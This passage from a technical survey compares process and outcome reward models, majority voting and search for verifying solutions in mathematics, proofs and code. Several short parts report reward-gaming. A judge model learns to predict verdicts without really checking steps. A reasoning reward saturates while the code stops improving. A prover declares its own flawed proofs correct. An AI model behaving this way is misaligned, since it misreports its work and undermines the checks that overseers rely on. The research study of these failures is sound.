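Plain sampling does better than search on coverage, because independent solutions vary more than solutions that share the same few prefixes. Coverage is the right measure if an automatic outcome check can pick out a correct solution. A user without such a check also has to choose among the 32 solutions, and search may still help with that.

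Checking steps during generation does not require step labels. The loss on MATH was about 20 points with the verifier trained only on final answers, instead of nearly 30. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise found that a value model trained on outcomes was competitive at ranking prefixes in beam search, while a PRM trained on automatically produced step labels did much worse. A method that combined both kinds of supervision did best, beating the outcome-trained model by 4.9% at the widest setting.

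Some results favour search. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), Monte Carlo tree search did best as the generation budget grew, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When the methods were compared by running time instead of generated text, best-of-N led at first. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) changed only the scores used to rank prefixes, keeping the model and search the same. When the scores were the probabilities the model assigned to its own text, widening the beam from one to four made no difference for one model and lowered two others' results by 3.9 and 5.4 points. With PRM scores, the same change raised results by 3.4 to 8.9 points, with the largest gain for the weakest model. But a wider beam also generates more text, so these gains don't show that search beats best-of-N when both generate the same amount.

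### Cheaper and more cautious searches

Beam search uses much of its computation to finish steps that it then discards. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which the PRM scores each candidate after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a step, and the program finishes only the best ones. Scores at 32 tokens had a correlation of over 0.78 with scores for the full step, and scores at 64 tokens had a correlation of over 0.9. Across mathematics benchmarks, this method reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 compared with ordinary beam search, at similar accuracy.

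That saving is relative to beam search, which is itself often more expensive than best-of-N. The method also inherits the PRM's errors. Cheshmi and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of discarding the best candidate,

$$\Pr(\text{best candidate rejected}) \le (N-1)\, e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best one's expected early score and any other's, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. "Best" here means the candidate that the PRM would eventually score highest. If the PRM prefers a wrong step, early rejection only reaches that step sooner. Liao and colleagues used a PRM more sparingly, to choose which openings to finish before a majority vote decided the answer.

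Other remedies make the search less dependent on the highest score. Joo and Klabjan keep a set of prefixes that score well but differ from one another, on the assumption that a PRM makes similar mistakes about similar text. If $q_i = 1$ when the program keeps prefix $i$ and 0 otherwise, their method maximises

$$\sum_i s_i q_i - B \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is the PRM's score, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes on a scale from 0 to 1, and $B$ reflects how wrong the PRM might be. The square root measures how far the total score could be off in the worst case. Keeping two near-copies incurs a penalty of $2B$, and keeping two unrelated prefixes a penalty of about $1.4B$. A slightly lower-scoring alternative can therefore displace a near-copy of the leader. This improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings, without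 further training of the model or the PRM.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses randomness instead. The program accepts or resamples each step with a probability that depends on the step's estimated correctness and value, so a high score makes a step more likely to be accepted but doesn't guarantee it. The program builds several solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the final answer. One overrated step can then spoil one solution without deciding the result, but a scoring error repeated across most of the solutions will still decide the vote.

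## Evidence from mathematics: selecting answers with step checks and with outcome checks

A PRM that guides a search badly may still rank finished solutions well. Most comparisons of PRMs and ORMs test this ranking by using best-of-N or a similar scheme to choose solutions to mathematics problems, then counting how many of the chosen solutions have the right final answer.

### Grade-school problems: similar answers, different reasoning

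Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error on GSM8K. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the system answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Only people could judge the steps, so raters read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten systems.

The generators all started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. One learned by imitating human-written solutions, a form of process supervision. Another started from five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. For each test problem, a generator wrote 96 solutions, and the system chose an answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted with a reward model's scores:

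$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} r_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$ and $r_i$ is its score.

| Generator learned from | Answer chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
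| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The generator's supervision had little effect on its answers but a large effect on its reasoning. Choosing an ORM or a PRM had little effect on either. The trace error rates are rough estimates, since the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters marked it and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

The ORM did well partly because it had learned to judge steps. Its predictions partway through a solution agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

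The researchers started training the PRM from the finished ORM because they had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. The last two rows of the table therefore show what a small number of step labels adds to an ORM.

Sound reasoning also helped when the system could decline to answer. With the PRM, skipping the 30% of problems with the lowest scores cut final-answer error from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The ORM gave a similar reduction with the same generator. The reduction was only threefold for the generator trained on final answers, perhaps because a verifier's confidence is less informative when right answers often come from faulty steps.

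### PRM800K and best-of-1,860

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison using GPT-4-based verifiers and far more step labels. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The solution ranked highest by the process reward model (PRM) was correct on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM selected a correct solution for 29 more problems than the ORM, and this lead grew with the number of solutions per problem.

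The PRM was ahead at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM, unlike the PRM, got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores too highly. On 234 questions from new science and mathematics exams, the PRM got 72.9% correct, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

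The method of combining step scores made little difference. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, each with neutral steps counted as good and as bad. The four versions scored between 77.4% and 78.2%, a range of four problems. The product does penalise longer solutions. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 for ten steps and 0.36 for fifty, while the minimum is 0.98 for both.

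The main comparison does not show that step labels caused the PRM's lead, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. The ORM trained on 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many as PRM800K contains. For the PRM, the researchers mostly gave labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong final answers. They labelled solutions in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct final answer.

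The labels also differed in quality. An automatic answer check accepts any solution that ends in the right number, whereas a person reading the steps can reject one that got there through faulty reasoning. The 5.8-point lead could therefore come from locating errors, from better examples or from cleaner labels. Training the ORM on PRM800K's solutions alone would not have made the comparison fair either, because so few of them are correct. Training it on a mix of those solutions and random ones did not improve it.

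### The same solutions, labelled three ways

To separate these causes, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with the large PRM standing in for the human labellers. They used models pretrained with about 200 times less computation, sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and labelled every set in three ways:

- The large PRM marked each step up to the first error.
- The large PRM gave one verdict per solution, "correct" only if it accepted every step.
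- A program compared the final answer with the answer key.

When the verifiers each chose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Labelling whole solutions with the large PRM worked better than labelling them with the answer key. The large PRM also produced the step labels, for the same solutions, so the difference between step and whole-solution labels from the large PRM shows the value of knowing where the first error is. The difference between the two kinds of whole-solution label shows the harm from crediting solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

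This is much better evidence for step labels than the 78.2% result, and the test did not favour them, since it counted only final answers. The main limitation is that these verifiers output a score without writing any analysis. The result also helps explain why Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference. A few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step supervision did better as the number of step labels grew.

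The researchers used the same setup to measure how much it helps to choose training examples carefully. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers used these scores to select a set in which 80% were the most convincing wrong solutions and the rest were the most convincing of those remaining. This form of active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. Retraining the selecting PRM along the way, as the main project had done, was unstable and did not improve results further.

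### Finding the first error

Best-of-N measures only indirectly how well a verifier checks steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly, using 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two mostly olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions have the right final answer. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error, and the researchers kept a solution only if three of up to five annotators agreed, discarding about 30%.

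The PRMs available at the time did badly on hard problems. The best had an F1 of 70.8 on GSM8K but only 21.0 on Omni-MATH. The table combines these early results with later ones from *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026).

| Verifier | How it judges | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
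| Math-Shepherd PRM (7B) | Scores only, trained on rollout labels | 31.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K (7B) | Scores only, trained on human labels | 56.5 |
| GenPRM (32B) | Writes an analysis, trained on step labels | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (72B) | Scores only, trained on filtered labels | 78.3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | General model with a prompt | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | General model with a prompt | 79.4 |
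| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model with a prompt | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning model with a prompt | 83.7 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning model with a prompt | 87.9 |

Reasoning models not trained on step labels now find errors better than PRMs built for the purpose. None of the models in the table is among the strongest of late 2026, so a current model could well do better. But the labels may limit how high scores can go. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three annotators all agreed only 48% of the time, even with a reference solution to consult.

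A model also judges solutions better when it can solve the problem itself. In Feng and colleagues' counts, DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly on problems it could solve and 69% on the others. Judging also improved when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary RLVR, which rewarded only correct final answers. The model's F1 on ProcessBench rose along with its accuracy, and often before it.

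A high ProcessBench score does not guarantee that a PRM will select answers well. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), one PRM had an F1 of 77.1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench and another had 47.2. When they guided a Mistral model's test-time search, the lower-scoring PRM did better in all three comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.2 points. With a stronger Qwen model, the higher-scoring PRM did better in two of the three.

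### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The verifiers of Lightman and colleagues read a solution and output numbers. A generative verifier first writes an analysis and then gives a verdict. If it samples $M$ analyses $v_1, \dots, v_M$ of a solution $x$, its score is the average probability that it ends with "Yes":

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(\text{“Yes”} \mid x, v_i).$$

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of verifier built from the same base models: an outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM) that only output scores, and an ORM and a PRM that write analyses. In mathematics, where the verifiers were trained on PRM800K, the score-only PRM beat the score-only ORM, in agreement with Lightman and colleagues. The smaller score-only ORM, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than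 a majority vote. Both verifiers that wrote analyses beat both score-only verifiers, and the ORM that wrote analyses was slightly ahead of the PRM that did. Step labels therefore gave an advantage only to verifiers that did not write out their reasoning.

One likely explanation is that a scoring ORM must learn during training which steps made a solution fail, while a writing ORM can check for the error each time it judges a solution. Lee and colleagues also confirmed that their ORMs use the steps. When they replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the ending unchanged, the ORMs' accuracy dropped sharply.

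The scoring PRM lost its advantage when training and testing used questions from 14 subjects, including law and health. It performed about as well as the scoring ORM, the writing PRM did worse, and the writing ORM did best overall. A language model labeled the steps for these subjects, and labeling errors probably hurt the PRMs. In a separate test, randomly flipping labels in PRM800K greatly reduced the scoring PRM's accuracy.

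Results on logic problems are mixed. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a process reward model choosing among eight solutions by a Qwen model averaged 61.5%, compared with 54.0% for majority voting. With a Llama model, it did better than majority voting on three datasets and worse on four.

Long solutions cause a further problem for PRMs. If a solution's score is the product of $T$ step scores, its logarithm is a sum of $T$ terms. When each term has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the errors add up to

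$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\Big) = T\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the typical error in the log score is about 0.3 after 10 steps and 1.0 after 100. An error of 1.0 means the score is wrong by a factor of 2.7. Under similar assumptions, Lee and colleagues prove that the expected squared log-error of a PRM grows at least linearly with length, while an ORM's stays below a fixed bound. In their experiments, both kinds of PRM were less accurate than the ORMs on long solutions.

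Writing an analysis takes much more computation than only giving a score. The scoring verifiers took about 0.0005 seconds per solution, compared with 0.031 for the writing PRM and 0.057 for the writing ORM. The writing PRM was faster because it stopped at the first error. Lee and colleagues recommend a scoring PRM when solutions are short, labels are clean and time is limited, and a writing ORM when solutions are long or subjects are mixed.

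### Selection compared with majority voting

Majority voting needs no verifier, so a verifier has to beat it to justify the extra computation. With reasoning models, the PRMs tested so far have mostly not beaten it. Feng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to choose among 8 to 64 solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on three competition sets. Across 24 comparisons, the PRM beat majority voting twice, tied 17 times and lost five times. A better verifier could have helped, because when QwQ generated 64 solutions per AIME 2025 problem, at least one was right on 93.3% of the problems, but both methods chose a right answer on only 76.7%.

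These comparisons used equal numbers of solutions, not equal computation. Processing a token takes computation roughly proportional to the model's size, so a 72-billion-parameter PRM uses about 2.25 times as much to read a solution as QwQ uses to write it. With the computation needed to generate and score 64 solutions, majority voting could have used about 208. The extra solutions might not have helped, since the vote was as accurate with 32 solutions as with 64, but the PRM would still have to give better results than the vote to justify its extra computation.

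In *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), a smaller PRM improved accuracy slightly. With 64 traces per problem from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, weighting the votes with a 7-billion-parameter PRM raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 86.7% to 87.5%, which is one more correct answer across four runs of 30 problems. On another competition, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 67.5%. A tiny network that used the generator's internal states as input outperformed the PRM by up to 4.2%. The network was trained on 10,000 automatically verified traces and added almost no computation.

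PRMs help weaker generators more. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that a PRM-guided search beat majority voting by 6.9% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 4.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Choosing among finished solutions accounted for more than half of each gain. With larger models, majority voting was hard to beat.

Verifiers that reason can produce larger gains, especially if they are stronger than the generator. In tests by Fan, Cong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in five mathematics sets. Majority voting averaged 67.8% accuracy, selection by a PRM trained on rollout labels averaged 69.2%, and selection by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had no verifier training, averaged 72.8%. At least one of the eight solutions was right 78.1% of the time.

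That comparison does not equalize computation either. If a 4-billion-parameter judge writes 1,800 tokens about a 500-token solution by a 7-billion-parameter model, judging takes about twice as much computation as writing the solution. The same judge model solved 86.7% of AIME 2025 problems by majority vote in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, so anyone with access to it would probably do better to have it solve the problems itself. A reasoning verifier is most useful for selecting answers when it is not already the better solver, and these tests do not cover that case well.

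Feng and colleagues had models judge their own solutions. When QwQ's judgements were used to select answers from 32 solutions per problem, its accuracy was higher than with majority voting by 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and by 5.6 points on a Chinese olympiad set. Its judgements were least reliable on the problems that were hardest for it. On one olympiad problem, it approved 55 of its 64 solutions, but only two of those 55 were correct. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 of its own solutions to the same problem, ten of which were correct.

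### A judge rewarded only for its verdict

A writing verifier usually learns from analyses that match known labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues asked whether it could learn to locate errors without any step labels. Their method, called TIPS, works as follows:

1. The judge reads a problem and a proposed solution.
2. It writes an analysis, then a label for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution.
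3. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels do not affect the reward.
4. GRPO makes every token of the successful responses more probable, including the analysis and the step labels.

The idea is that a model judging a solution will give the right verdict more often if it checks the steps properly. In one example, a solution claims that $0^{(5^{6431564})}$ equals 1 because any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. A model whose analysis identifies this swap of base and exponent will also reject the answer. Rewarding correct verdicts in training therefore also makes proper checking more frequent.

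Training on only 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than any trained PRM in the comparison and slightly below o1-mini. The ordinary instruction-following version of the same model rose from 63.8 to 77.7. Two earlier methods that derive step scores from outcome labels reached only 41.5 and 45.3 with about 197,000 solutions. Neither method writes an analysis. With the same amount of training, TIPS improved F1 by 13.9 points when the model wrote an analysis, but by only 0.7 points when it was asked directly for the labels.

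Fan, Cong and colleagues support the idea with a bound from information theory. Let $Z$ be the analysis, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true verdict, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything. If the judge's verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information the analysis contains about the steps. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the verdict before the analysis, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose the two verdicts are equally likely before the analysis (1 bit), the judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels determine the verdict (0 bits). The analysis must then contain at least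 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

This bound cannot explain the high F1 by itself. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit, so the bound cannot exceed that. Identifying the first error in an eight-step solution, or finding that there is none, can require up to $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits. A judge could satisfy the bound by learning that a solution contains an error without learning which step is wrong. The ProcessBench results provide the evidence that it also learns the error's location.

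Those results do not hold for every model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdict accuracy kept improving during training, but F1 peaked early and then fell. The model had apparently found a way to predict whether a solution was wrong without fully checking it. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not have this problem. The researchers suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the responses start getting shorter.

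Step labels may still be valuable for verifiers that do not write an analysis. On ProcessBench, the method proposed in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* beat a PRM trained on step labels in the same setup by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained with much more step supervision, did better overall. TIPS shows that a reasoning model may need far fewer step labels, because it can already judge many steps and training mainly has to reward it for doing so carefully.

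### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In ProcessBench, annotators found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The rate rose with problem difficulty for all the models that generated the solutions, and none stood out. These were open models from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

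The figures do not separate solutions that reached the right answer by luck from those that recovered from a mistake. A solution that corrects its mistake and finishes properly counts as flawed, just like one in which two errors cancel. On ProcessBench, a verifier has to reject these 521 solutions and identify the first wrong step. Lee and colleagues required verifiers to accept the same solutions, because they were testing whether verifiers could recognise a right answer after an earlier error. Their PRMs did particularly badly on this test, and those with 7 billion parameters did worse than those with 1.5 billion. Rejecting a solution is a mistake if the solution recovered from its error, but it is what someone checking the reasoning would want if the solution was only lucky.

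Sound reasoning matters most in proofs, where the task is to produce the argument itself. The statement to prove is given, so there is no final answer to check against a key, and one invalid step can leave the theorem unproved. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and then approve proofs with obvious flaws.

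### Grading whole proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checks them without a reference solution. Its verifier reads a finished proof, lists the problems it finds and gives one score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap gets 0. To train the verifier, mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs. The verifier's reward, leaving aside a check of its format, was

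$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the mathematician's.

This is outcome supervision in form, because the verifier learns from a single score for the whole proof. But that score depends on whether the steps are valid, so the verifier has to check them instead of just comparing answers.

However, a verifier could still earn this reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while describing a flaw that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to check whether the problems listed in the verifier's analysis are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the second checker's rating. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained equally accurate. TIPS has no similar check on whether the explanation for a correct verdict is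 also correct.

The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the accuracy of the self-assessment. A proof that deserved a 0 earned 0.24 if the model scored it 0 with a sound explanation, and nothing if the model claimed a score of 1. The self-assessment reward was meant to correct the model's tendency to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

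As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof several times and used the second checker to check whether the reported problems were real. A proof got a low score if enough analyses reported confirmed problems, and a 1 if none did. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely.

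For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses to check each one. It kept the 64 highest-scoring proofs, used the flaws reported in the analyses to write improved versions, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Mathematicians graded the final proofs.

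Repeated checks can make a weak verifier strict. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw and the analyses are independent, at least one of 64 will find it 99.9% of the time. Repetition also increases false alarms. If each analysis has a 1% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, a perfect proof fails at least one of its 64 checks almost half the time, so it is very important to train the verifier not to report false flaws. Repetition does not help with errors the verifier can't detect. The checks were informative at least on the competition problems. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64, and when a proof fell short, the model had usually identified the real gap itself.

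## Evidence from code and agent tasks

The usual outcome check for code is a set of tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing fifty tests is much stronger evidence than matching one number, since a faulty program will rarely give fifty right results by luck. But tests usually can't check half a function, because it produces no result to compare. Parsers, type checkers and compilers can check some unfinished programs exactly, while ordinary mathematical prose has no such tools.

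### Exact checks on unfinished programs

A parser checks whether a text follows the grammar of the programming language. A type checker also checks whether each value is of the kind that the surrounding code expects. Suppose a model writes the bakery calculation in TypeScript, a language that lets programmers declare the type of each variable, and begins with this line:

`const trays: number = "six";`

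The line promises a number and supplies text. Nothing the model writes later can make it valid, so a type checker can reject the program here, before the rest of it exists. Now suppose the model declares both quantities correctly and then writes:

`const rolls: number = trays + rollsPerTray;`

If a program should multiply 6 trays by 15 rolls per tray to get 90 rolls, but a line adds them instead, it gives 21. The line still passes the type checker because adding two numbers gives a number. A test on the finished program would reveal the mistake, and a reader who knows the problem would also notice it.

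A type checker's rejections are therefore reliable, which makes it useful even though passing it is weak evidence that the code is correct. In the earlier calculation for 100 steps at 95% accuracy, a checker that caught only half of the bad lines and never rejected a good one would raise the chance of a flawless program from 0.6% to about 7%.

The timing of a check also matters. If the first example stops after `"six"`, without the semicolon, the model can still add `.length`, which turns the text into the number 3. A check after every token must therefore determine whether any continuation would have the right type. In type-constrained generation, a program does this by tracking which types the current expression can still reach and blocking every token that leads only to type errors. The model never has to go back to fix such an error, but blocking can also push it into code it would rarely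 write. If the model chose the wrong type because it misunderstood the task, the result will be a well-typed program that fails its tests.

Some languages support stronger checks. In Dafny, for example, programmers state what a function must guarantee, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the guarantee. If the result must equal the number of trays times the rolls per tray, the verifier can reject code that adds the two numbers without running it. A tree search can verify each function as soon as the model finishes it and extend only the branches that pass, using a formal check where it would otherwise rely on a PRM's score.

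This check may accept a wrong function if the guarantee is too weak, or reject a correct one if the verifier fails to find a proof, so a rejection is weaker evidence of a mistake than a type error is. A series of verified helper functions may also fail to solve the task, just as a series of valid tactics in Lean may fail to complete a proof.

Checking prefixes helps most when the model cannot revise its work. A compiler can check a finished program in one pass and report errors with their line numbers, so a model that reads the report and fixes those lines gets much of the same benefit from an outcome check.

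### A one-layer verifier for Python test cases

Botta and colleagues tested a learned prefix check on a simple coding task. They gave the open 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama a function that appends an item to a Python list and asked for eight test cases. They ran 100 such prompts, requesting 800 cases in total, and calculated the score by dividing the number of distinct correct cases by 800.

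The method was the same as for their bracket strings. A single linear layer read CodeLlama's internal state after each token and estimated whether the text so far was correct. Generation could go back four tokens, up to four times per output. The table compares this method with plain sampling at three levels of randomness, with standard errors from five runs.

| Sampling | No verifier | Verifier and backtracking |
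|---|---|---|
| Unlikely tokens excluded | 0.660 ± 0.042 | 0.714 ± 0.011 |
| All tokens allowed | 0.504 ± 0.025 | 0.639 ± 0.061 |
| All tokens allowed, higher temperature | 0.269 ± 0.025 | 0.440 ± 0.026 |

In the first row, which uses the best settings found for plain sampling, the verifier's lead is a little more than one standard error of the difference, so it could be chance. In the last row, where the model makes far more mistakes, the lead is nearly five standard errors.

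A verifier that returned random scores reached 0.663 at the best settings, so backtracking at arbitrary points hardly helped. An exact rule-based verifier reached 0.719, so the trained verifier had almost no room to improve. A deeper network predicted errors slightly better but did not increase the number of correct cases.

More intervention often made the results worse. Erasing ten tokens at a time lowered the score to 0.622. Botta and colleagues suspect that the generator had become the bottleneck, so each extra rewrite risked another mistake. Intervening whenever the verifier's estimated probability of an error exceeded 50% gave a score of 0.676, compared with 0.714 when the threshold was 90%.

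Generating several candidates for each line and keeping the one with the highest score gave 0.684 with two candidates but only 0.559 with eight, perhaps because the verifier kept choosing similar lines and duplicates did not count. The task is also unusual in that one bad line need not affect the next, because each test case is nearly independent of the others.

### Learned checks on lines and on reasoning

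Type checkers cannot detect a wrong formula or a poor plan, so researchers have trained PRMs for code, mostly with labels from running programs. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) describes a PRM that judges code line by line. It is trained on hard rollout labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*, but with tests instead of an answer key.

The method finds the first bad line by binary search. It tests completions of the first half of the program, then moves to a later line if any pass and to an earlier one if none do. For a 100-line program, this takes about seven rounds of completions instead of 100. The search is sound in principle, because if a prefix has no correct completion, adding lines to it cannot create one. In practice, a few failed completions do not prove that no correct completion exists, and a completion can pass even when the prefix contains a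 faulty line, by redefining whatever that line defined.

PRLCoder, from *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025), trains its PRM on lines of code that a teacher model has rewritten in two ways, one meant to change what the line does and one meant to preserve it. The system compiles and runs the results to verify the labels. Training with this PRM raised the pass rate by 10.5% over the base model and by 5.1% over reinforcement learning with outcome supervision, with larger gains on complex programs. As in the planted-error experiments in mathematics, a teacher's artificial mistakes may be easier to detect than a model's own.

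*RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two methods that evaluate more than single lines. CodePRM uses execution results to label the reasoning steps that precede the code, then uses a verifier trained on those labels to find and correct faulty steps. Outcome-refining process supervision searches over alternative programs, measures how each one runs and has the model criticise its own work. It improved correctness by 26.9%, but that gain comes from search, execution and criticism together, so it does not isolate the value of checking steps.

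To avoid the time it takes to run code, Bruches and colleagues used a reward model to predict whether a new unit test will run, cover more of the program and catch more planted bugs. The model's average F1 across these three predictions was 0.69. That may be enough for a quick filter, but a developer learns far more by running the test.

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score the reasoning a model writes before its code. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a version with a subtle flaw, such as a factual error or a missing step. The verifier learned to prefer the better version in each pair. It gives the whole reasoning text one score, so it supervises the process without locating the error.

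In reinforcement learning, this score counts only if the program passes every test:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\, R_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

The condition matters because code can fail despite a sound plan, for example when the model forgets to import a library, or pass by luck despite a flawed one. When the researchers removed the condition, the reasoning score rose to nearly its maximum within 50 training steps while the code stopped improving.

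With the condition in place, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 58.5% across HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, four widely used sets of programming tasks. The same model averaged 50.4% before training and 54.9% after training on test results and format alone. The verifier picked the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, where guessing would give 50%, but it was apparently still useful for ranking programs that had already passed the tests.

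The reasoning reward did only slightly better than a simpler one. Fan, Zhang and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that depended on whether a program failed to compile, crashed, failed a test or passed. After 400 steps, the model trained with this reward solved 24.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 25.3% for the reasoning reward and 27.1% for the two combined. There were 166 problems, so the highest and lowest scores differ by five problems.

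In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) obtained exact step labels without training a PRM. They trained a model to read a finished program and predict which statement runs next and what value and type a variable then has. An interpreter supplied the correct answers by running the program line by line. They then trained the model to write code, with test results as the reward. It averaged 57.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for a matched version that had learned to predict only the final inputs and outputs. Because the checked steps came from running programs rather than writing them, the result suggests that practice with exact step feedback transfers to a related task.

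Step scores have also helped models write tests. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a faulty program and asked for an input that triggers the bug, together with the correct output. A PRM scored the model's bug analysis, test design and output prediction separately, and these scores counted only if the finished test succeeded. On 437 tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 28.8% of the time, compared with 25.9% for a model trained on outcomes, a difference of 13 tasks. Part of the gain may come from a second change, since the model also learned from attempts that triggered the bug but predicted the wrong output.

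### Partial credit from tests

Individual test results give more information than a single pass-or-fail verdict. A program that passes 45 of 50 tests is usually closer to correct than one that passes none, and measuring this requires no extra test runs. Partial credit for passing some tests is still outcome supervision, because it judges a complete program and does not identify the faulty line. But it can give different rewards to programs that all fail, which helps in RLVR because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward.

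In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs over several attempts. All-or-nothing rewards were identical within 60% to 70% of the groups. Rewarding the share of tests passed produced far fewer such groups, but the resulting model did worse on CodeElo, a set of contest problems.

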